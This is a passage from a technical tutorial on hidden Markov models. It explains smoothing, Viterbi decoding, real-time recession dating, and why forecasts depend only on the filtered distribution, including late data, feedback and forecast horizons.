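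How much waiting helps depends on the model. Suppose the state moves more slowly, with a variance of 0.01 per step instead of 1, while the measurement error stays the same. The filtered variance is then 0.095 and the fully smoothed variance is 0.050, so later data remove nearly half of the variance. But the first extra observation achieves only 18 per cent of that reduction, and it takes ten to achieve 85 per cent, because many later readings carry information about a slow-moving state but each is weak evidence.

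### Why a correct model revises its estimates

Smoothing will revise estimates even when the model is correct, so a revision does not imply that the earlier estimate was a mistake. One can calculate the typical size of these revisions beforehand.

On the evening of day 2, the guard can already work out how the next morning's observation would change the estimate for day 2. If the director has no umbrella (probability 0.343), the estimate will fall to 0.799, and if the director has one (probability 0.657), it will rise to 0.927. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.883, which is the current filtered estimate. If the guard expected the estimate to rise on average, the current estimate would be too low.

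The same reasoning gives the size. The error in the filtered estimate has two parts: the revision, which later data will remove, and the error that remains after smoothing. When the model is correct these parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

filtered variance = average smoothed variance + variance of the revision.

This is the law of total variance. For the random walk, it gives 0.618 = 0.472 + 0.146 with one further observation and 0.618 = 0.447 + 0.171 with all later observations. The typical final revision is therefore the square root of 0.171, or about 0.41, compared with a typical remaining error of 0.67. In the earlier example, the filter's mean was 10 and the next reading was 13. That reading puts the estimate of the new state at 11.85 and raises the estimate of the previous state by 0.382 × 1.85, from 10 to about 10.7.

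In models that are not Gaussian, smoothing is only guaranteed to lower the variance on average, and a particular later observation can raise it. Counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, the guard's filtered variance for day 2 is 0.883 × 0.117 = 0.103. It rises to 0.161 if no umbrella appears on day 3 and falls to 0.067 if one does. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.099, and the remaining 0.004 is the variance of the revision to the guard's estimate.

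Revisions that tend to go in one direction, or that were predictable from data available at the time, are evidence that the model is wrong, but the mere fact that estimates are revised is not.

### The most likely path

Smoothing gives a probability for each day separately, but sometimes the question is about the whole sequence. A speech recogniser, for example, has to find a sequence of sounds that makes words, and picking the most likely sound at each instant may not produce words.

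Suppose that a state can be A, B or C, and that after two days of data only three histories are possible:

- A on both days, with probability 0.4;
- B on both days, with probability 0.3;
- C and then B, with probability 0.3.

The most likely path is A, A. But the state on day 2 is B with probability 0.6, so the most likely path ends in a state that is probably not the current one. Choosing the most likely state for each day separately gives A on day 1 and B on day 2, a sequence with probability zero.

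Zucchini and MacDonald call the day-by-day choice *local decoding* and the choice of a whole sequence *global decoding*. The standard method for the latter is the *Viterbi algorithm*, which Andrew Viterbi published in 1967. It resembles the forward algorithm, with a maximum in place of the sum. Let v_t(x_t) be the probability of the best path that ends in x_t, jointly with the observations so far. Then

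v_t+1(x_t+1) = p(y_t+1 | x_t+1) × max [p(x_t+1 | x_t) v_t(x_t)], taking the maximum over x_t.

The program also stores the x_t that gave each maximum. At the end, it takes the state with the largest v and follows the stored states back to the start. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the record.

The guard starts with v_0 = 0.5 for both rain and dry weather. On day 1, v is 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 for rain and 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.070 for dry. On day 2, the values are 0.198 and 0.019. On day 3, v is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.198 = 0.014 for rain and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.198 = 0.048 for dry. The most probable path therefore ends dry, and tracing it back gives rain on days 0, 1 and 2. Its probability given the three observations is 0.048 / 0.120, or about 0.40, so there is about a 60% chance that it is wrong on at least one day. With longer records, the probability of any one path becomes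 tiny.

Local and global decoding agree for these three days, and in real data they usually agree on most days. Zucchini and MacDonald fitted a three-state model to yearly earthquake counts from 1900 to 2006, and the two methods chose different states only in 1911, 1941 and 1980. To measure the Viterbi path's accuracy, they also simulated 100,000 steps from such a model, where the true states are known. The path had the correct state about 93 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was lowest for the rarest state, which it identified correctly 87 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the model is exactly right, so one should expect lower accuracy on real earthquakes.

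The filter and the Viterbi algorithm use the same observations to estimate the present state. Their estimates can still differ, because the filter adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a state, whereas the Viterbi algorithm keeps only the most probable one. In the example above, a forecaster who started from the end of the Viterbi path would start from A, although B is more probable.

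### Dating recessions

Economists who want to know when a recession began can usually wait for the answer. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets the official dates, and it waits before announcing them. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, recalls that in April 1991 the committee announced a recession that had begun the previous August. The committee later dated the end of that recession to March 1991, the month before the announcement.

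A hidden Markov model can do a similar job mechanically. The state is recession or expansion, and the observation is the quarterly growth rate of gross domestic product (GDP). Hamilton reports that annualised growth averaged −1.2 per cent in quarters the NBER counts as recession and 4.5 per cent in expansions, with a spread of more than 3 points in each group. The two groups overlap considerably, so one quarter's growth often gives little indication of the state. But phases tend to last. An expansion continued into the next quarter 95 per cent of the time, and a recession 78 per cent.

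In Hamilton's example, growth of 6 per cent is followed by a weak quarter of 1 per cent. The filtered probability that the weak quarter belongs to a recession is 0.11. Suppose growth in the next quarter is −6 per cent. If both groups follow bell curves with the means above and a standard deviation of 3.4, the backward factor multiplies the odds of recession in the weak quarter by about eleven. This raises the probability from 0.11 to roughly 0.57, so the recession may well have started a quarter earlier than it first seemed.

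Chauvet and Hamilton (2006), in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points*, tested this kind of model on the figures the government had published at each date. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years, so a test on today's figures would give the model information that nobody had at the time. With the original figures, and with parameters estimated only from data then available, the filtered probabilities became considerably less reliable. They found that waiting for one more quarter of GDP, or one more month in a version with monthly indicators, reduced the risk of misclassifying a quarter or month.

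Part of that gain comes from revised data rather than smoothing. During the extra quarter, the agency revises its first estimate of growth for the quarter in question, so the model gets a better observation of the same state as well as a new observation of the next one. Hamilton gives both reasons for the delay. In the random walk, one step of waiting brings 85 per cent of the gain, which suggests that a one-quarter delay is sensible, but that example doesn't show how much of the GDP model's improvement came from each source.

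Since 2005 Hamilton has published a recession index based on fixed-lag smoothing with a lag of one quarter. The rule in the 2010 paper declares a recession when the index rises above 65 per cent and declares it over when the index falls below 35 per cent. The rule then uses all the data available at that point to choose the starting or ending date.

In the 2008 financial crisis, such a rule dated the start of the recession accurately, but too late to serve as a warning. In October 2008 the index stood at 46.9 per cent. The figures then available showed growth of 0.9 and 2.8 per cent in the first two quarters of the year, which was little evidence of a recession. In January 2009 the agency reported a fall of 3.9 per cent for the last quarter, and the index jumped to 88.4 per cent. The same report raised the smoothed probabilities for earlier quarters above one half, as far back as the last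 quarter of 2007, which the NBER had chosen as the starting point a month before. By January, everyone already knew that the economy was in serious trouble.

According to the list of calls in Hamilton's *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, the rule first signalled the pandemic recession on 30 July 2020, dating its start to the first quarter. It later dated the end to the second quarter, which was already over when the first call was made. The dates can also be inaccurate. In the part of the list that Hamilton reconstructed from old data, the recession of the early 1990s lasts from the end of 1989 to the end of 1991, far longer than the NBER's figure of about eight months. Later data improve the dates only as far as GDP distinguishes recessions from expansions.

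Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger's model uses four monthly indicators instead of GDP: employment, industrial production, personal income and sales. Hamilton reports that when the data for September 2008 first came in, the filtered probability of recession for that month was 99.2 per cent. A month later, the filtered probability for October was only 16.1 per cent, because production and income had grown again. But with the October data included, the probabilities for July, August and September were all above 80 per cent. Three such months in a row were enough to signal a recession under Chauvet and Piger's rule. The October estimate suggested that the recession might already be over, but later data confirmed that it was not.

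Their probabilities also appear on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site as Chauvet and Piger's *Smoothed U.S. Recession Probabilities*, where the whole history changes as new data arrive. In the autumn of 2012, the newest value, for August, was almost 20 per cent. Values that high had hardly ever occurred outside recessions in the published history, so some commentators concluded that a recession was certain.

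They had compared two kinds of estimate. Later data had flattened many temporary bumps in the older points on the chart, but the newest point had no later data, and at the end of a record a smoothed estimate is the same as a filtered one. Chauvet explained this in a letter to Cullen Roche, an investment manager who had made the comparison on his blog and withdrew it. Chauvet wrote that real-time probabilities are very noisy and have even gone above 50 per cent without a recession following. Calculated Risk (2012), in *The Recession Probability Chart*, quoted Piger's rule of three consecutive months above 80 per cent, and a single month near 20 per cent fell far short of that.

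The blogger SoldAtTheTop made a better argument for worrying in *Recession is a real probability*. The post collected the highest value ever published for each month, before any downward revision, and found that none had reached 20 per cent without a recession within six to eight months. This at least compared the unrevised August peak with other unrevised peaks. Still, by Chauvet's count, the United States had had only eight recessions since 1959, which are few to base a rule on. By the following February, the August figure had been revised to 1.7 per cent (SoldAtTheTop, 2013, *Recession probability declines in November*). Hamilton's index did not signal another recession until 2020.

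Even the newest value on such a chart describes the state about two months earlier, because sales figures arrive late. Chauvet could give a probability for August 2012 only at the end of October. Estimating the state in October itself would have required predicting two months ahead.

The revisions continue, though in quiet times they are small. Chauvet and Piger's recession probability for August 2025 was 0.96 per cent on 1 October 2025 and 0.70 per cent by 30 December. Testing a forecasting method on the later version of such a series gives the method information that no forecaster had at the time. Hamilton's *GDP-Based Recession Indicator Index* avoids this problem because its values never change after publication. Its value for the first quarter of 2026, 7.0 per cent, used GDP figures up to the second quarter, and every earlier value also used one quarter of later data. Readers can therefore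 compare the newest value with the old ones, as some wrongly did with the Chauvet and Piger chart in 2012.

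## Why the filtered distribution is enough for forecasting

Later data helped economists date past recessions, but by the time the data arrived, those quarters were over and no longer needed forecasting. Launay and colleagues left smoothing out of their method for forecasting French electricity demand. They wrote that they needed the filtered distribution to produce forecasts, whereas smoothing only refines the estimates of past states and does not affect the quality of online predictions. They did not prove this, but the proof is short and shows what assumptions the conclusion requires.

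### The argument

Let B be any event that concerns only the future, such as an umbrella on day 4, or at least one umbrella in the next two days. Its probability is

p(B | y_1:t) = Σ p(B | x_t, y_1:t) p(x_t | y_1:t) = Σ p(B | x_t) p(x_t | y_1:t), summing over x_t.

The first step splits the probability according to the present state. The second removes the old observations from p(B | x_t, y_1:t), because they can't change the probability of B once x_t is given. By the Markov property, each future state depends only on the state before it, and each future observation depends only on the state at its own time.

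So every forecast is an average of one number per state, weighted by the filtered distribution. *Sequential Bayesian Inference for Implicit Hidden Markov Models and Current Limitations* (Jacob, 2018) calls prediction a by-product of filtering for this reason. On day 3 the guard's probability of rain is 0.191. The probability of at least one umbrella on days 4 and 5 is 0.837 if day 3 is rainy and 0.660 if it is dry, so the forecast is 0.191 × 0.837 + 0.809 × 0.660 = 0.694. The calculation does not use the guard's beliefs about the weather on days 1 and 2.

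Smoothing improves the estimates of past weather but not the forecast, because it uses the same observations as the filter. The missing umbrella on day 3 improves the estimate for day 2, but the filter has already used it, more directly, to estimate the weather on day 3. If a colleague told the guard what the weather had really been on day 2, the forecast would change, because that would be new information.

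### Why an earlier smoothed estimate is no substitute

Starting a forecast from a smoothed estimate of a recent day can give the wrong forecast, even though smoothed estimates are more accurate on average. Suppose the guard takes the smoothed probability of rain on day 2, which is 0.799, and applies the transition rule to get 0.7 × 0.799 + 0.3 × 0.201 = 0.620 for day 3. This is more than three times the filtered probability of 0.191. Continuing to day 4 gives a probability of 0.584 for an umbrella, where the correct figure is 0.463.

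The mistake is to apply the plain transition rule to the smoothed estimate for day 2, which already uses the day 3 observation. The missing umbrella lowers that estimate a little, but it is mainly evidence about day 3, and this calculation discards most of that evidence. It would discard all of it if each day's weather were an independent, fair coin toss. The smoothed probability for day 2 would then be the same with or without an umbrella on day 3, while the filtered probability of rain on day 3 would be 0.818 with an umbrella and 0.111 without one.

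A method that estimates the whole history at once gives the right starting point for a forecast, because its estimate for the last day is the filtered one. Launay and colleagues considered one such method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples of entire histories. They rejected it for online use because they would have had to re-estimate every past state after each new observation, when they wanted only the last one.

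### What the argument assumes

The proof relies on five premises:

- The next state depends only on the present state, and each observation only on the state at its own time.
- The forecaster knows the parameters of the model, such as the guard's 0.7 and 0.9.
- All observations up to now have arrived.
- The computation is exact.
- The target lies wholly in the future.

Smoothing is indirectly useful when the parameters are unknown, and the filtered distribution itself can be misleading when the model is wrong, but these are separate problems. The other premises can fail even when the forecaster has a correct model with known parameters.

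Exact computation matters least, because the forecast is a weighted average and the size of the error in the weights limits the error in the forecast. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, use this to bound the error for all future events at once. If the guard rounds 0.191 to 0.2, the probability of rain becomes 4.9 per cent too high and that of dry weather 1.2 per cent too low. The error in the probability of any future event, however complicated or distant, must then lie between these two figures. The effect of each rounding error also fades as the filter is updated, so a coarse approximation can be used indefinitely. In one of Feng and Meng's examples, a hidden regime changes with probability 0.2 at each step, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the regime. A filter that can take only 29 different values gives the probability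 of every future event to within about 10 per cent.

Rounding errors can build up when forecasters simulate the future instead of calculating it. If a program draws the next observation from its forecast, feeds it back into the rounded filter as if it were real, and repeats, each rounding error affects the next draw. To keep the probability of every possible sequence of 10,000 steps within the same 10 per cent, Feng and Meng's version of this method uses 3,139 values instead of 29. A program can avoid this buildup by drawing one present state from the filtered distribution and then running the original hidden model forward from it. It uses the approximate distribution only once, so the error does not grow with the length of the simulation.

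A particle filter may reprocess recent data to reduce its random errors, but this only improves its approximation to the filtered distribution. The forecast still uses only that distribution.

### Late and out-of-order data

When an observation is missing, the filter can make its prediction for that day and skip the correction, as Launay and colleagues do. For example, if the guard was ill on day 2, he does not know whether the director had an umbrella. The predicted probability of rain on day 2 is still 0.627, and predicting forward from it without a correction gives 0.551 for day 3. If the director then has no umbrella on day 3, the probability of rain that day falls to 0.133. This filtered probability is the right basis for a forecast, because the argument holds for whichever past observations the forecaster has.

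The difficulty arises when a colleague tells the guard on the evening of day 3 that there was an umbrella on day 2. Given all three observations, the probability of rain on day 3 is 0.191, but the guard would get 0.408 by treating the late report as evidence about day 3. The umbrella is evidence about day 2, and how it affects the probability for day 3 depends on how the weather on the two days is connected, given the other observations, which can't be recovered from the single number 0.133.

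A guard who has kept the earlier results can go back to the prediction for day 2, correct it to 0.883 and run the filter forward again to 0.191. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the same problem in a robot that processes motion readings 200 times a second and occasionally receives satellite positions 300 milliseconds late. The program keeps the last second of estimates, so it can insert a late position at its true time and recompute the 60 steps since then. If it applied the late position to the robot's current state, the estimated path would jump.

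Taken literally, the textbook's procedure counts later measurements twice. It inserts the late measurement into the smoothed estimate for that time and then applies the later measurements again on the way forward. The guard's smoothed estimate for day 2 already accounts for the missing umbrella on day 3, and using that observation again would give 0.169 instead of 0.191. The recomputation should start from an estimate that used only earlier observations.

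The guard could also avoid going back by keeping the joint distribution of today's weather and the weather on day 2 until the late umbrella report arrives. The report is then an observation of one part of the current state, so the ordinary correction step can handle it. This is called *enlarging* the state, and *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design* (2025) uses it for biogas plants, where some measurements have to come from a laboratory. When an operator takes a sample, the program adds a copy of the plant's state at that moment to the state vector and removes it once the result arrives. Several samples can be at the laboratory at once, and their results can come back in any order.

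Keeping past states in the current state is a way of smoothing. *Bayesian Inference of Discretization Error Means in ODEs via Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (2026) implements its fixed-lag smoother as a filter whose state contains the present value and the L values before it, and each new observation corrects all of them together. Smoothing can therefore influence online prediction when data arrive late, because the forecaster must either do some smoothing or rerun part of the filter to the same effect. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026) uses a smoothing-based update for measurements that cross a network from many sensors before reaching the filter. In the linear case, this update recovers the estimates that the filter would have produced if every measurement had arrived in order. The forecast still depends only on the distribution of the present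 state.

Using late data can considerably improve a filter's estimates. Rosato, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements*, simulated an infectious disease in a population of 10,000 over two years. One source reported infections every day without delay, and another reported every third day, three days late. An ordinary particle filter used only the daily reports. Its estimated probability of an outbreak had a mean squared error of 0.049, averaged over 50 simulations with one outbreak each. A second filter could also use the late reports because it re-simulated the last seven days at every step, and its error was 0.011. With two outbreaks per simulation, the errors were 0.056 and 0.020 respectively. The second filter had more data, so the improvement reflects both the extra reports and the reprocessing.

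Going back to include a late observation takes more computation with particles. According to *Efficient delay-tolerant particle filtering* (2010), moving the particles backwards to the time of the observation takes as much computation as rerunning the filter from there. Some methods therefore test whether a late observation is likely to be useful and discard it if not. Discarding it is often harmless, because if the effect of a filter's starting point fades over time, so does the effect of including or missing one old observation. *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023) uses this fading, called forgetting, to limit the computation. Its method runs the corrected filter alongside the original until the two merge, so the expected computation stays below a fixed limit however late the observation is. The time they take to merge also indicates how late an observation must be before one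 can ignore it.

The filtered distribution is therefore still enough for forecasting when data arrive late, if the forecaster stores enough of the recent past to cover the delays that matter. In a stable filter this amount is fixed, so the method is still suitable for online use.

### Targets that include the hidden past

On day 3 the guard might want to forecast the number of rainy days from day 1 to day 5. Two of those days are in the future, but the others are not, and the guard never saw the weather on any of them. Here the filtered distribution of today's weather is not enough. The expected number is the sum of the five probabilities of rain given the three observations:

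0.862 + 0.799 + 0.191 + 0.376 + 0.451 = 2.68.

The first two are smoothed probabilities. If the guard used the filtered probabilities written down on days 1 and 2, the sum would be 2.72.

Even the smoothed probabilities are not enough to compute the full distribution of the total, because the weather on one day is related to the weather on the next. Given the three observations, the probability that it rained on both day 1 and day 2 is 0.730, but multiplying the two smoothed probabilities gives 0.689.

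We can solve this without a backward pass by enlarging the state to a pair, today's weather and the number of rainy days so far. The count rises by one on each rainy day, so the next pair depends only on the present pair and the model is still Markov. Running the ordinary filter on these pairs gives the following distribution on day 3.

| Rainy days so far | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.183 |
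| 2 | 0.587 |
| 3 | 0.165 |

The mean is 1.85, which equals the sum of the smoothed probabilities of rain for days 1 and 2 and the filtered probability for day 3. In effect, the filter on pairs does the smoothing as it runs, but only for the total, so the guard can't use it to find out which days were rainy. The number of rainy days by day 5 is the count in that day's state, so the guard can predict it like any other future quantity.

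An epidemiologist forecasting total infections for the current month can do the same by adding the month's running total to the state and resetting it on the first of each month. Forecasting the month's *reported cases* is easier because the reports so far are known exactly. Only the remaining days need a forecast, and the original filtered distribution is enough for those.

A moving total, such as rainy days in the last seven, takes more memory. Each morning the oldest day leaves the window, and a guard who has kept only the total cannot tell whether to subtract one. The state must contain the weather on each of the seven days, which makes 128 combinations instead of at most 16 for today's weather and a count. Feng and Meng show that the difficulty can remain even when nothing is hidden. They study a stream of zeros and ones in which each digit is a noisy copy of the one n steps earlier.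 Storing the number of ones in the last n digits takes about log₂ n bits, but keeping that number up to date with a fixed accuracy takes memory that grows in proportion to n.

The length of the current spell of weather is also part of the hidden past. On day 3, the probability is 0.619 that a dry spell began that day, 0.126 that it began on day 2, and 0.065 that it began on day 1 or earlier. The remaining 0.191 is the probability of rain. The guard needs these figures to forecast the dry spell's total length, but needs only today's weather to forecast how much longer it will last, because in this model the chance of a change is 0.3 every night.

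### When the age of a spell matters

That constant chance is a strong assumption, because it means that a spell lasts exactly n days with probability 0.7^(n−1) × 0.3, a *geometric* distribution. A single day is the most likely length, and a spell that has lasted three weeks is no closer to its end than one that began this morning. Many real phases, such as the stages of an illness or the sounds in a word, have a typical length.

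Suppose that weather of either kind always lasts at least two days, and after that changes with probability 0.5 each night. Two guards are certain that it is raining, but the first knows that the rain began today and the second knows that it began yesterday. Their filtered distributions of the weather are identical, yet the first should forecast rain tomorrow with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. The correct probabilities of seeing an umbrella tomorrow are 0.9 for the first guard and 0.55 for the second. Because tomorrow's weather now depends on yesterday's as well as today's, estimates of past states would improve the forecasts of someone who filtered only the weather.

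A model with other distributions of spell length is called a *hidden semi-Markov model*. It becomes an ordinary hidden Markov model when the state includes the time since the spell began. The example needs only four states, rain or dry, each on its first day or later. With K kinds of weather and D ages, there are K × D states. The extra computation is modest because each day a spell can only continue or give way to the first day of another. One prediction step therefore takes about K²D multiplications instead of (KD)², which is 120 instead of 3,600 for two kinds of weather and 30 ages.

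The filtered distribution of weather and age together is then enough for forecasting, and the guard needs no separate smoothing. If the chance of a change stops varying after some age, all older spells can share one state, which keeps the computation within a fixed limit. If the chance keeps varying, the number of ages to track grows with the record, so the forecaster has to cap the age and accept an approximation.

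### Observations that depend on earlier states

Some instruments measure change, such as a wheel sensor that records how far a vehicle has moved since the last reading. That distance depends on both the vehicle's previous and current positions, which violates the assumption that each observation depends only on the state at its own time. *Remarks on stochastic cloning and delayed-state filtering* (2025) describes the usual fix, which is to include a copy of the earlier state in the current one.

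The filtered distribution is still enough for forecasting when each measurement depends on both the current state and the one before it. The next reading will depend on tomorrow's state and today's, so the distribution of today's state contains everything that the past can contribute. This holds provided that the program corrects the two states jointly before it drops the older one. The standard smoother fails with such measurements, because its backward pass assumes that once the next state is known, later measurements add nothing about the present one. *GNSS-based Lunar Orbit and Clock Estimation With Stochastic Cloning UD Filter* (2026) uses satellite signals whose measured change depends on two successive states, so it has to derive a different backward step. If a measurement reaches back two or more steps, a forecaster also needs copies of earlier states, because the next reading will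 depend on them too.

### Feedback from observations

Feedback breaks the first premise too. Take the noisy random walk again, but let an operator push the state down by half of each reading:

x_t+1 = x_t − 0.5 y_t + w_t.

In the earlier example, the filter predicted 10, the reading was 13 and the filtered mean became 11.85. The operator now subtracts 6.5, so the forecast for the next state is 5.35. If the prediction and the reading had both been 11.85, the filtered distribution would be the same, but the operator would subtract 5.93 and the forecast would be 5.93. The filtered distribution alone therefore does not determine the forecast.

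The forecaster can fix this by including the latest reading, which is already available. Bannai and Kurisaki prove more generally that, given the present state and the past observations, the future is independent of past states. The filtered distribution and the relevant past observations are therefore enough for forecasting, and smoothed estimates of earlier states still add nothing.

Forecasts more than one step ahead also change because the operator will react to tomorrow's reading, which the forecaster must therefore predict together with the state. Two steps ahead, the mean is half of 5.35, or 2.68, and the variance is 0.25 × 1.618 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.65. The middle term comes from the error in tomorrow's reading, which the operator will partly mistake for a movement of the state. Despite these mistakes, the operator makes the state easier to predict, since the variance without feedback would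 be 2.62.

If the operator acts on the filtered mean instead of the raw reading, the filtered distribution is again enough by itself, because it determines the action. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a device that extracts energy from a series of quantum systems produced by a hidden source. The device's choice at each step affects both the energy it gains and what it can learn about the source. The paper shows that the device can do as well by storing only its current distribution over the hidden states as by storing its entire history of actions and results.

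Feedback can also depend on much more than the latest reading. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) notes that every random process is Markov if its state is its complete past, but that this compresses nothing. Enlarging the state can therefore always make the filtered distribution enough in principle, but for online forecasting the claim fails when no state of limited size is enough. If an operator reacts to the average of all past readings, the state needs only two more numbers, their sum and their count. But an operator who searches the whole record for earlier patterns that resemble the present one may force the forecaster to keep all of it.

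## How far ahead: the horizon of prediction

A forecaster with the correct filtered distribution can predict any number of steps ahead, but the present state usually matters less the further ahead the target is. How quickly its influence fades depends mainly on the transition rule, and much less on how well the forecaster knows the present.

### Predicting without corrections

To predict h steps ahead, the forecaster applies the predict step h times, starting each round from the result of the last:

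p(x_t+h | y_1:t) = Σ p(x_t+h | x_t+h-1) p(x_t+h-1 | y_1:t), summing over x_t+h-1.

The forecast is not corrected between steps, because the observations needed to correct it do not exist yet. Russell and Norvig describe prediction as filtering without new evidence. The guard's probability of rain rises from 0.191 for day 3 to 0.376 for day 4, 0.451 for day 5, 0.480 for day 6 and 0.492 for day 7. It approaches the long-run share of rainy days, 0.5, which the guard could have predicted without watching the director.

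The distance from 0.5 is 0.309 on day 3, then 0.124, 0.049 and 0.020. Each distance is 0.4 times the one before. To see why, let a be the chance that rain gives way to dry weather overnight and b the chance of the opposite change. If the probability of rain today is p, then tomorrow it is

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p.

The value that this step leaves unchanged is π = b/(a + b). Subtracting π from both sides gives

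tomorrow's probability − π = (1 − a − b) × (today's probability − π).

With a = b = 0.3, π is 0.5 and the factor is 0.4. The probabilities π for rain and 1 − π for dry weather form the *stationary distribution*.

The factor is also the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, whose rows here are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). An eigenvalue is the number by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it does not change. The stationary distribution is such a vector, with eigenvalue 1. Any departure from that distribution raises the probability of one kind of weather by as much as it lowers the probability of the other, so the departure is a multiple of (1, −1). The matrix turns (1, −1) into (0.7 − 0.3, 0.3 − 0.7), or (0.4, −0.4), so the second eigenvalue is 0.4.

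Two guards with opposite beliefs about day 0 came to agree within days, partly because of the same factor of 0.4. It reduces the effect of old mistakes just as it reduces the effect of knowledge about the present. A guard who wrongly starts from the smoothed estimate for day 2 gets a probability for day 3 that is 0.429 too high. The error falls to 0.172 for day 4, 0.027 for day 6 and less than 0.001 for day 10. Choosing the right starting estimate therefore matters most for short-range forecasts, though it also matters for longer ones if the state changes slowly.

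### A formula for the horizon

Let d be the present distance from the long-run value, λ the second eigenvalue and ε the distance at which the forecaster no longer cares about the difference. After h steps the distance is d|λ|^h, which is at most ε once

h ≥ ln(d/ε) / ln(1/|λ|).

For the guard on day 3, with ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 3.7, so the prediction is within 0.01 of one half from the fourth day ahead onwards. If the guard knew the current weather for certain, d would be 0.5 and the right-hand side would be 4.3. Perfect knowledge of the present extends the horizon by only about half a day, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of d. The transition rule has a far larger effect. If the weather changed with probability 0.05 a night instead of 0.3, λ would be 0.9, and the prediction of a guard who knew today's weather would take 38 days to come within 0.01 of one half.

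In *Exercise 15.2 [markov-convergence-exercise]* of Russell and Norvig's textbook, students start from umbrellas seen on days 1 and 2 and plot the probability of rain for each of the next 20 days. Most of the plot is flat because the probability quickly approaches one half. It differs from one half by 0.004 five days ahead and by about four billionths twenty days ahead.

The practical value of a forecast shrinks even faster than these distances. Suppose the guard knows today's weather and scores each forecast by its squared error, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25. Using today's weather lowers this by 16 per cent for tomorrow, 2.6 per cent for the day after and 0.4 per cent for the third day. The improvement shrinks by a factor of λ² a day, compared with λ for the distances. This supports Russell and Norvig's warning that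 predicting the actual state will fail beyond a small fraction of the *mixing time*, roughly the time the chain needs to approach its stationary distribution.

With more than two states, the distance is usually a sum of several parts, each shrinking at a rate set by its own eigenvalue. The part with the largest eigenvalue other than 1 eventually dominates, and the formula then becomes a good approximation.

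### Thirty years of earthquakes

Zucchini and MacDonald used their three-state model of yearly earthquake counts to forecast from 2006, when the data end, to as far as 2036. In the fit reported in *Estimation by direct maximization of the likelihood* (Zucchini and MacDonald, 2009), the three states average 13.1, 19.7 and 29.7 earthquakes a year. The probability of staying in the same state the next year is 0.955 for the quietest state and 0.803 for the most active.

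| Year | Steps ahead | Probability of the quiet state | Mean forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 | 0.951 | 13.7 | 8–21 |
| 2008 | 2 | 0.909 | 14.1 | 8–23 |
| 2009 | 3 | 0.871 | 14.5 | 8–25 |
| 2016 | 10 | 0.674 | 16.4 | 8–30 |
| 2026 | 20 | 0.538 | 17.5 | 8–32 |
| 2036 | 30 | 0.482 | 18.0 | 9–32 |
| Long run | | 0.444 | 18.3 | |

(The published table gives 2009 a horizon of 5, but the probabilities are those for three steps.)

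The interval widens almost entirely at its upper end. The quiet state remains the most likely throughout, so low counts stay plausible, but the probability of the most active state rises from 0.021 to 0.145. The most likely count rises only from 13 to 14, so publishing that number alone would hide most of the change. The intervals also include the variation of yearly counts around each state's average, which a forecast of the state alone would leave out.

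The second eigenvalue is 0.914, so the distance from the long-run distribution halves about every eight years. In the umbrella model it halves in less than a day. The probability of the quiet state is 0.507 above its long-run value in 2007 and still 0.038 above it in 2036. By the formula, the mean forecast will not come within 0.1 of 18.3 until about 2049.

These horizons depend on the model that Zucchini and MacDonald chose. Their two-state model has a second eigenvalue of 0.806, which gives a half-life of about three years. Their four-state model has a second eigenvalue of 0.952 and a half-life of about fourteen years, although it fits the data hardly better than the three-state model. The second eigenvalue can also be misleading, because it measures how slowly the most persistent component decays, not how large that component is. The three- and four-state models both imply a correlation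 of about 0.19 between counts ten years apart, compared with 0.07 for the two-state model.

The long-run values are uncertain too. Zucchini and MacDonald simulated 500 series from the three-state model and refitted the model to each one. The 90 per cent limits for the long-run probability of the quiet state were 0.109 and 0.716. A forecast for 2036 depends heavily on that probability, so the interval of 9 to 32, which treats the fitted parameters as exact, probably understates the uncertainty.

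### When the present never fades

The usual conditions for convergence to a single stationary distribution, as Zucchini and MacDonald state them, are that the chain is *irreducible* and *aperiodic*. A chain is irreducible if every state can eventually lead to every other. It is aperiodic if the possible return times to a state are not all multiples of some whole number of steps greater than one.

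Suppose the guard moves to a new installation and does not know whether its climate is wet, with rain on 80 per cent of days, or dry, with rain on 20 per cent. The state now consists of the climate and the day's weather, and the chain is reducible because a wet climate never becomes a dry one. If the umbrellas seen so far make a wet climate 90 per cent likely, the probability of rain on a day ten years from now is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Old observations remain useful for forecasts at every horizon because they are evidence about the climate, which does not change.

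In some reducible chains, the current state's effect on predictions still fades. A machine that breaks down permanently with probability 0.1 a day can't return from "broken" to "working", but every prediction converges to "broken". The effect of whether it works today is multiplied by 0.9 for each further day ahead. The present state can matter forever in a reducible chain only if the chain has at least two separate groups of states it cannot leave, or one such group that is periodic.

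In the simplest periodic chain, the weather changes every night, and the second eigenvalue is −1. If the probability of rain starts at 0.191, the predictions alternate between 0.809 and 0.191 forever. If the weather instead changed with probability 0.7 each night, the eigenvalue would be −0.4, and the predictions would still alternate above and below one half but would approach it.

Chains that barely satisfy the conditions are hard to distinguish from those that do not. If the weather changes with probability 0.001 a night, today's weather shifts the forecast probability by more than 0.01 for over five years. A forecaster working a month ahead can treat this chain as reducible.

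### Stationary, random-walk and unstable states

A continuous state may have no long-run distribution to approach. Take the noisy random walk again, but multiply the state by a constant c at each step:

x_t+1 = c x_t + w_t.

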